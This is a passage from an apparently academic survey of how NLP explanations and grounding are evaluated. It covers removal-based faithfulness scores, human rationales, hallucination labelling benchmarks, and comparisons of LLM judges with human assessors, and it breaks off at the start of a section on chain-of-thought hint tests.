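Removal tests can also be applied to human rationales, to see whether the words people mark are the ones models need. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this with six datasets: Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI, SST and WikiAttack. WikiAttack is a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. SST had no marked rationales, so Carton and colleagues derived them from people's ratings of the individual phrases in each review.

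They tested four types of model: logistic regression, random forests, an older kind of neural network called an LSTM, and RoBERTa, which was generally the most accurate. They subtracted the usual sufficiency score from 1, so a higher score is better.

Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, and their sufficiency was lower than with logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. The rationales were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. The likely reason is that the simpler models were never very confident, so removing text could not lower their confidence much. This would make any rationale look sufficient, and would also explain why human rationales had very low comprehensiveness with these models.

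Carton and colleagues correct for this by giving the model an empty text. They call the difference between its confidence on the full text and on the empty text the null difference, and they expect a rationale to account for at most that much. They rescale both scores so that an empty rationale gets 0 and the full text gets 1. If the model in the film example gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive, the null difference is 0.40.

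| Rationale | Corrected comprehensiveness | Corrected sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| left, smiling | 0.40/0.40 = 1.00 | (0.85 − 0.50)/0.40 = 0.88 |
| superb | 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 | (0.60 − 0.50)/0.40 = 0.25 |

The correction made a large difference for WikiAttack. When a comment contains no attack, annotators have little or nothing to mark, and the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. The nearly empty rationales therefore looked highly sufficient until Carton and colleagues applied the correction. On FEVER, the correction removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between claims the source supported and claims it refuted.

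A model can also lose confidence without becoming less accurate. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, so RoBERTa lost some confidence when it saw only the marked text, but its accuracy went up. On e-SNLI, a sufficiency of 0.77 came with a large drop in accuracy. When Carton and colleagues both trained and tested RoBERTa on the marked text, its accuracy rose above that of the model that used full texts.

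They take results like this as a hopeful sign that human rationales can help train models. But in e-SNLI, annotators knew the correct label, and the rules did not let them mark any words in the premise of a neutral pair. A model trained on the marked words could learn that an empty premise means "neutral" without understanding the sentences. The human rationales would then unintentionally work like a Trojan explanation.

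### What a low score can mean

A human rationale can score badly because the annotator missed evidence, the model relied on different evidence, or the test was misleading. Carton and colleagues give examples that help separate these cases.

One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The source names the album in one sentence and gives the date in the next, but the human rationale leaves out the title. The rationale's sufficiency is 0.005, and the annotator is at fault, because nobody could verify the claim from the marked words alone. In a WikiAttack comment, the annotator marked one personal attack and missed another. Removing the marked attack had almost no effect, because the other remained.

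Another example, from e-SNLI, is harder to classify. The premise says that a man sits on a couch, and the hypothesis says that he is laying down on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". When those two words were removed, the model lost nearly all its confidence that the sentences contradicted each other, for a comprehensiveness of 0.999. It also lost nearly all its confidence when given only those two words, for a sufficiency of 0.002.

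Carton and colleagues consider the rationale sufficient and blame the model for not learning that sitting and lying down are incompatible. The comprehensiveness score suggests instead that the model did respond to the two words but may also have needed "man" and "couch" to tell that both sentences described the same person. That would be reasonable, since one person can sit while another lies down. The e-SNLI instructions encouraged annotators to skip words that appeared in both sentences, so the rationale may be incomplete. Whether the score exposes a fault in the model, the marks or the metric depends on what evidence a person considers enough.

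More tests can narrow down the cause. If the score recovers after a researcher adds words that other annotators marked, the original rationale was probably incomplete. If it doesn't, the researcher can look for the words that do affect the model and ask whether people accept them as evidence. People would not accept "I", but they would probably accept "left smiling", so a model that relied on that phrase would be using evidence that is different from A's but no worse.

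Carton and colleagues also developed a way to find redundant evidence. They removed random words from a human rationale, a few more at a time, and tracked how quickly the corrected scores fell. They interpret the two curves together:

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Likely property of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | It is brief, and most of its words matter |
| Slowly | Fast | Its words are redundant |
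| Slowly | Slowly | Many of its words are irrelevant |
| Fast | Slowly | Its words depend on one another |

If either "superb" or "left smiling" is enough for a model's prediction, a rationale containing both remains sufficient after losing one. Its comprehensiveness falls quickly, because the omitted expression stays in the text when the rationale is removed, and the model can still use it.

The human rationales for Movie Reviews, SST and WikiAttack were mostly redundant. Those for e-SNLI and MultiRC contained words that depended on one another, which makes sense because both tasks require a model to combine pieces of text. On FEVER both curves fell quickly. Carton and colleagues describe this as a sign of irrelevance, but according to their own table it is a sign of brevity.

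### The problem of unnatural inputs

Without "left" and "smiling", the film review reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and I". The model's confidence fell to 0.50, but this could be because it lost evidence or because it had rarely seen a text that broke off like this. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this objection in detail and credits its most concrete version to Hooker and colleagues, who argued that the two causes are hard to tell apart when a model's performance falls.

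Hase and colleagues don't find that version convincing. If a trained model becomes less confident when some words are removed, removing those words did change its prediction, even if the resulting text is strange. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would not be the model being tested.

Their own objection builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people expect an explanation to show how a model has learned to interpret evidence. When a model reads text unlike anything in its training data, its response depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words, which a researcher tests by replacing each word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. Every score then depends on the model's response to a symbol it learned nothing about.

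Hase and colleagues propose training models on reduced texts as well as full ones. For each training example, they added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but the removal scores changed considerably. The best comprehensiveness that a random search could find on BoolQ fell from 56 to 32 points out of 100. They think unfamiliar inputs make the test too easy, because it is simpler to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

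The extra training also changed which explanation method looked better. The table shows sufficiency for LIME and Anchors on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that e-SNLI builds on. Anchors is a method that looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model also trained on reduced texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |

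Lower is better, so Anchors was ahead on the ordinary model and LIME on the other.

This remedy works best for someone who is training a model anyway. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines faithfulness to require that the model has been trained or adjusted for the altered inputs used to test it. By that definition, the removal tests in ERASER are not valid tests of faithfulness. That seems too strict for an auditor, who has to assess the model that people are already using. Training on incomplete texts might also make a model spread its reliance over more words. The researcher would then measure the model's process more accurately, but only after the training had changed it.

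*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) changes the test rather than the model. It keeps the top 20% of words and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts. It then does the same with 50 random sets of words of the same size and reports how many of them the rationale beats. In its example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with 0.78 confidence, and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive".

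| What happens to the other words | Confidence | Random sets beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.72 | 92% |
| Replaced | 0.61 | 68% |

Removing any words may disrupt the model's prediction, so it helps to compare the rationale with random words. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on four English datasets. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random words. Half of those 18 beat between 45% and 50% of the random sets, so they were closer to useless than to misleading. An ordinary sufficiency score would not have revealed either problem.

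Switching from deletion to replacement changed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 cases. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat 86% of random sets under deletion and 43% under replacement. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave the higher score, possibly because deleting 80% of a long review leaves text that barely resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, although both tests could share a flaw even when their results agree.

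They also compared faithfulness with human rationales directly. For three models on e-SNLI, they detected no correlation between how well attention matched the human marks and how many random sets it beat. With about 400 items per model, a weak correlation could have gone undetected, and the restrictions on what e-SNLI's annotators could mark may have hidden a stronger one. But the result fits ERASER's finding that agreement with people is a poor guide to faithfulness.

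Another response to the objection is to remove words less abruptly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" tests, which keep or blank out each word at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Huang and Chan found that these tests favour methods that give high scores to everything. In a 13-word review, a method whose scores average 0.5 keeps 6.5 words on average, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps 2.6. The first may look more sufficient simply because the model sees more text. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

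Their correction makes comparisons fairer, but it may not solve the original problem. The soft tests blank out a word by setting its numerical representation to zero, which models don't normally encounter either. When Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, setting their representations to zero reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with a mask symbol. The difference may not be the same for the newer Llama and Mistral models that Huang and Chan tested.

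Removal tests are also harder to interpret when language models write whole answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text by removing sentences from the prompt and checking whether the new output still supports the original statement. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method, because models could write plausible text from memory. A small change could mean that the explanation chose the wrong sentences, or that the model never needed the prompt. The check also relies on another model to decide whether one text supports another, which is the kind of judgment removal tests were supposed to avoid.

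Researchers still use both scores despite these problems. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them and two other measures to six models, and notes that many researchers now replace words to avoid the side effects of deleting them.

### When removal tests disagree

Even on natural inputs, comprehensiveness and sufficiency could favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove this using an invented model with four input features. The model is fully confident when all four are present, and each rationale contains two of them.

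| Rationale | Confidence with it alone | Confidence without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. This reversal does not depend on measurement error or strange model behaviour, since both scores are exact and adding features never lowers the model's confidence. The proof shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. They also occur outside invented examples. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations that do best on one removal measure, based on how few words it takes to change a model's decision, may do worst on sufficiency.

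Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither score is the correct measure of faithfulness, because a rationale doesn't specify which claim is being made. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Shanklin and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. But Jacovi and Goldberg look at how people interpret an explanation, while Shanklin and colleagues ask what would justify that interpretation in a particular setting, considering the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose.

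For the film review, a developer who suspects that the model relies on "I" should use comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. Someone who wants a short quotation that preserves the model's prediction should use sufficiency.

Their main case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit. The notice has to state the principal reasons for the decision, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley method, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors.

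The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference profile of someone who only just qualified, rather than an ideal customer. One of the example methods in the official guidance also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

How to treat factors that work together is less clear. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to a risk score, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns the combined factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either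 of the listed ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem, but it can miss factors that led to a penalty. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing just one makes no difference, so neither would get any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why dividing joint effects among the factors should determine which reasons an applicant sees.

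## Support by a source: when a text counts as grounded

A researcher can test whether a model's output depended on the word "superb" by deleting it and running the model again. This kind of experiment cannot show whether a source supports a statement, because support is a relation between two texts and someone has to read both. Suppose a system summarises the film review as "The reviewer saw the film in a cinema". One annotator may accept this because the reviewer "left smiling", while another may object that the reviewer could have been leaving a friend's house.

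A widely used standard is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. They count a statement as attributable if a "generic hearer" would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]". The statement must first make sense on its own, so the pronouns in "He won it six times" have to be replaced with names.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that the generic hearer is an idealisation and that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Their main example is a news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, in 1963 he became the youngest person ever to wear a green jacket, and by 1986 he had six. A model's summary includes the claim that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Winners of the Masters receive a green jacket, so a golf fan would probably consider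 the summary fully supported, but someone who doesn't follow golf would have no reason to connect the jacket with the tournament.

Researchers who use an LLM judge have to settle such cases in its instructions, and their rules differ. The judge in *Averaging Bias* has to reject a sentence when in doubt. Under one prompt in *FaithLens* (2025), the judge only has to decide whether the document strongly implies the statement. The judge in *WinSyn* (2026) has to count common knowledge as supported. A judge would probably reject the cinema sentence under the first rule but might accept it under the second. The third rule doesn't settle the green jacket case, because the judge still has to decide whether the custom is common knowledge.

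### How much a reader may add

Ding and colleagues gave the disputed cases their own classes and used these classes to build VeriGray, a dataset of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, some written by GPT-5. In their definitions, D is the document, s is a summary sentence, and ⊨ means "logically implies". E is knowledge of the world. It excludes knowledge of the language, which they treat as part of every document.

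| Class | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but without such equivalents | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, but D and E together do not imply it | 12% |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | About 3% |
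| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different classes | Under 1% |

The few remaining sentences make no factual claim. The sentence about the Masters is out-dependent. One of the ambiguous sentences states that a factory was relocated because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

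About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, meaning they were fabricated or contradicted the source, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A researcher who allows outside knowledge could report from these labels that 6% of the sentences lack support, while one who forbids it could report up to 22%.

The definitions make annotators' decisions easier to check, especially because anyone who chose "out-dependent" had to cite a reliable web page. But annotators still have to judge where language ends and world knowledge begins. Golf writers use "green jacket" to mean a Masters title, so an annotator could treat the phrase as vocabulary and the summary as supported. The out-dependent class also includes both summaries that rely on outside knowledge to interpret the document, as with the jacket, and summaries that add a true fact the document never touches on. A reader who wants only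 what the source contains has more reason to object to the added fact.

A second annotator reviewed each label instead of labeling from scratch, so the procedure doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same class. For most classes, the annotators also rechecked any label that conflicted with the output of one of five language models. GPT-5 was one of the five, which may have helped it in the later test of automatic detectors, where it did best.

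Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried to separate borderline cases in *FaithBench*, using less formal classes. Like many researchers, they call unsupported text a hallucination. A hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. A clear hallucination that isn't benign is "unwanted". Cases where the answer may depend on whom you ask are "questionable". Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries had divided automatic detectors, so the results don't show how often models hallucinate in general.

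Ding and colleagues consider these definitions too subjective and relabelled some of the sentences. In one case, the passage describes the Booker Prize as in its 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. Bao and colleagues' annotators all accepted the summary sentence, but Ding and colleagues call it out-dependent because the reader has to know when the 46th prize took place.

Another correction by Ding and colleagues is less convincing. In the passage, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. The original annotators all called this an unwanted hallucination, while Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous. The original annotators were probably right, because "its" most naturally refers to Turkey.

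FaithBench annotators agreed less when borderline summaries were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries alone. It fell to 0.58 when Bao and colleagues included all the summaries and used three categories: consistent or benign, questionable, and unwanted. Annotators could discuss their disagreements after a first round of independent work, in which alpha could be as low as 0.

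Which classes counted as hallucinations also changed how the models compared. This table shows the share of summaries with a hallucination and the rank, where 1 is best, for four of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3) | 56% (3) | 67% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |
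| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7) | 74% (7) | 79% (5) |

The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so Claude and Llama differ by one summary in the first column. Claude's later drop in rank is larger and comes from 13 summaries whose worst fault was a benign hallucination. In VeriGray, which does not count true additions as unfaithful, the same model had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, at 3%.

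Ambiguous wording can divide annotators even when they have the same background knowledge. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports this wording if it means that Merkel was responding to Brexit and to Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump had commented on both.

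Professional linguists working with Koupaee and colleagues judged 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries (17%) to be ambiguous, compared with under 1% in VeriGray. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Of the 131 sentences, 29% involved implicit reasoning, which Ding and colleagues would usually classify as implicit support or outside knowledge. The source texts also differed. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic evaluators agreed better with the human labels. Ambiguity probably caused some of the earlier disagreement between evaluators and labels, although ambiguous sentences may also be difficult in other ways.

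### Supported by the reference, or true

Whether a true but unsupported statement is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in question answering, where researchers often compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin, which lies on the River Spree", but the reference answer is only "Berlin". The detail about the river is true, but it isn't in the reference.

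Valjakka and colleagues separate two standards. R is the reference, c is any claim in the answer, and a value of 1 means that the answer counts as a hallucination:

- Reference faithfulness: y = 1 if R does not support some claim c.
- Factual correctness: y = 1 if R contradicts some claim c, or if some c is a specific factual claim and is false.

The answer about the Spree is a hallucination by the first standard but not by the second. If the model had put Berlin on the Rhine, the answer would be a hallucination by both.

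To see which standard LLM judges apply, Valjakka and colleagues had three small models answer 300 questions each. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking outside sources where necessary. A second person labelled 300 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. Several LLM judges then labelled the answers, once with a prompt about faithfulness and once with a prompt about factual correctness. The table combines the results for all 900 answers, of which the first person labelled 499 correct and 401 wrong.

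| Judge | Correct answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Correct answers flagged, correctness prompt | Wrong answers missed, faithfulness prompt | Wrong answers missed, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 flagged most of the correct answers under the faithfulness prompt, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under that prompt and the correctness prompt. Two capable judges can evidently interpret the same instructions differently. A drawback of the correctness prompt was that all three judges missed more of the wrong answers.

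Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of extra detail by removing elaborations from answers and running the faithfulness prompt again. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which is consistent with a drop from 73 to 32 in a set of 138 correct answers. Elaborations therefore explain more than half of the false positives, but not all.

They are false positives only if the goal is to find false answers. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right goal for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. A reader who wants to know what a document contains would want a warning about the Spree. The high agreement among annotators in this study is not evidence that people agree about support, because they were answering a different question.

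### One unsupported sentence in a longer text

Most summarization benchmarks give each summary a single human label. The usual definition counts a whole summary as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* tests whether annotators apply this rule.

A summary of the film review might read: "The reviewer admired the acting. The reviewer left happy. The reviewer saw the film twice." The review supports the first two sentences but not the third. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, which is 0. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator who judges by overall impression might call the summary faithful.

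The benchmarks have no human labels for individual sentences, so the study used five open-weight LLM judges with 4 to 32 billion parameters to score each sentence. For each judge, it correlated the minimum and the mean of the sentence scores with the human label. A higher correlation for the mean would suggest that annotators give credit for a mostly accurate summary. Each cell shows the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

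| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

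The mean did better with all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and with three of the five on each of the other two benchmarks. HaluEval is the largest of the four and gives the clearest result, with margins of error of only 0.01. The margins on the other three are between 0.06 and 0.10, larger than many of the differences. But Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator. If that is true of the labels used here, the HaluEval result is not evidence of how people judge summaries, and only AggreFact-Other provides consistent evidence of that.

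The minimum could also do worse because it is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences at random, it will reject 27% of fully supported three-sentence summaries and 57% of those with eight sentences. *Averaging Bias* proves that the judge's mistakes could produce the pattern only if its error rate exceeded a threshold, which was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. The other two benchmarks had no threshold. An annotator checked 492 sentences without seeing the judges' answers, and every judge's error rate was below the threshold. This makes the objection much weaker, though a single error rate may not capture mistakes that cluster in certain summaries.

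The more direct evidence comes from a manual audit of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed the rejected sentences in up to 25 such summaries from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence that all five judges rejected | Rejected sentences that the annotator confirmed as unfaithful |
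|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The audit found real errors in some summaries labeled positive, but it doesn't show that annotators chose to tolerate them. Annotators who apply the strict rule but miss each error with some probability will reject a summary with several errors more often than a summary with one, so their labels will partly follow the mean. Clearer instructions might help if annotators are tolerating errors, but if they are missing them, they need shorter texts to check.

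Asking about each sentence separately and then applying the strict rule would help in both cases, but may not be enough. *Averaging Bias* repeated the analysis on two datasets with human labels for sentences, this time splitting each sentence into smaller claims, and the mean again did better with every judge.

These results complicate the common practice of ranking automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels. If annotators passed the three-sentence summary, a checker that flags the invented second viewing loses a point, and one that misses it gains a point. The second checker would agree better with people but be worse at applying the strict definition. Disagreement with people doesn't show that a checker is good either, since one that rejected summaries at random would also disagree with them, so someone has to verify the errors a checker reports.

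LLM judges are a weak standard for this purpose. The five judges in *Averaging Bias* were fairly small and worked under a strict rule, so they could reject sentences that annotators had reasonably accepted using background knowledge. The audit covered only sentences that all five had rejected, so it could not find errors they had all missed. The annotator who reviewed those sentences also had reason to suspect something was wrong with them.

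### Whether an LLM can replace the annotator

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, between human assessors and GPT-4o. The assessors were provided by NIST, the US standards agency, for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and uses them to write an answer. The study covered 45 submissions, each a set of cited answers from one system, on 36 topics. For each sentence, the assessor and GPT-4o decided whether the first cited passage gave it full, partial or no support. The instructions recommended asking whether one could accurately say "according to the citation" before the statement, much as in AIS.

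The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label first on the other 14. The kappas below are calculated from the published totals.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact match with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

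The higher agreement in the second column may be partly due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. But the two conditions used different topics, and those in the second may have been easier to judge. Seeing GPT-4o's label could also have improved some judgments by prompting assessors to look again for evidence. To separate these effects, researchers could use the same topics in both conditions and show assessors some deliberately wrong labels. Assessors chose "no support" where GPT-4o had chosen "full support" in 6.3% of cases when they could see its label, compared with 5.9% when they could not, which is a small sign that they did not simply defer to it.

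Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to judge 537 pairs of sentences and passages on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. This independent judge agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the assessor.

| | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the first assessor | Exact match with GPT-4o | Exact match with the first assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics judged from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 | 51% | 31% |
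| Topics judged with GPT-4o's label | 0.27 | 0.07 | 52% | 37% |

The study of disagreements that Thakur and colleagues call unbiased excludes the 56% or 72% of cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so its kappas do not estimate either one's overall reliability. Suppose the independent judge was always right, and the other two were right whenever they agreed. On the topics judged from scratch, GPT-4o would then have been right about 78% of the time and the first assessors about 70%, a smaller gap than the kappas suggest.

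Some of that lead may reflect the independent judge's strictness more than GPT-4o's accuracy. The judge chose "full support" for half of the 537 pairs, while the first assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. A stricter judge might have sided with the assessors more often. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o more than with the assessors, but it used the same prompt, and language models can share biases.

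The errors that Thakur and colleagues describe come partly from inattention. One answer states that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". In another case, an assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles, though the quoted passage does not mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or gave partial credit because a passage had a similar theme.

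At least one of the judgments that Thakur and colleagues count as GPT-4o's mistakes is debatable. An answer states that Swift's relationship with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner was controversial because of the age difference. The passage describes the relationship as possibly illegal in many states but doesn't report a controversy. GPT-4o labeled this "partial support", which a careful reader could defend.

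The human and GPT-4o scores ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means the order is identical. Rankings can be similar despite many individual disagreements, for example if strict assessors lower every system's score by about the same amount.

A model and human raters can also give similar average scores while often disagreeing about particular answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, scored groundedness from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's scores averaged 1.667 and the human raters' averaged 1.632, but their kappa was only 0.40, even with partial credit for near misses. A judge like this might be good enough to compare chatbots, but not to tell a student whether a particular answer is grounded.

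TREC has continued to use LLM judges for support. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels the track needed. The organisers say the labels' reliability needs more investigation. Automatic judges did poorly on the related question of whether a passage is relevant to a topic. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best entries agreed with human assessors only 30% to 34% of the time.

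### Correcting human labels with a model's help

If people miss errors that models can find, researchers could use models to correct existing labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, quoted any unsupported text they found and gave reasons. Two authors then reviewed cases in which at least one model disagreed with the dataset's label. They covered all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

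| Who disagreed with the dataset | QAGS-C: adjudicated label matched the model | SummEval: adjudicated label matched the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |

When both models disagreed with the original label, the new label matched the models' label in 71% of QAGS-C cases and 87% of SummEval cases. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that language models can detect subtle errors that annotators miss. The audit in *Averaging Bias* supports this, but their procedure favoured the models in several ways.

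The adjudicators could see each model's reasons and the text it had quoted, which may have helped them find real errors but may also have persuaded them. Palta and colleagues found that arguments from a language model could change people's ratings even on commonsense questions. The adjudicators also had no detailed guidelines and applied their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote among the original label, the two adjudicators and the two models, so whenever the adjudicators were split and the models agreed, the models' side won by three votes to two.

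The procedure also made one of the reported improvements almost inevitable. The share of QAGS-C cases in which the dataset and both models agreed rose from 82.6% to 88.9%, but it could not have fallen, because nobody reviewed the cases in which all three already agreed. Any errors that the annotators and both models had missed therefore remained in the dataset. For SummEval, the rise from 84.8% to about 92.4% is partly an extrapolation, because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unreviewed cases would follow the same pattern as the first 100.

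A fairer test would include some cases on which everyone agreed and show the adjudicators the relevant passages without revealing which label the models preferred. It would also need a written rule about using outside knowledge, or the adjudicators might replace one unstated standard with another.

Researchers can also correct for overlooked evidence without a model by changing how they combine human labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators searched for evidence about each claim. If one found evidence that supported or refuted the claim and the other two chose "not enough information", the first annotator's label became the final one, whereas a majority vote would have discarded it.

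The rule makes sense if people disagree mainly because some of them fail to find the right passage. The same study provides some support for this. Two other annotators relabelled 50 claims with the chosen passage in front of them, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. But the rule gives the same priority to an annotator who misreads a passage or fills a gap from memory, as some of the TREC assessors may have done.

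## Stated reasoning: whether a model names what influenced it

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is harder to check than a summary. Readers can compare a summary with its source, but they cannot tell from a chain of thought alone whether it names what influenced the answer. Researchers therefore often introduce an influence themselves and see whether the model acknowledges it.

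### The hint test

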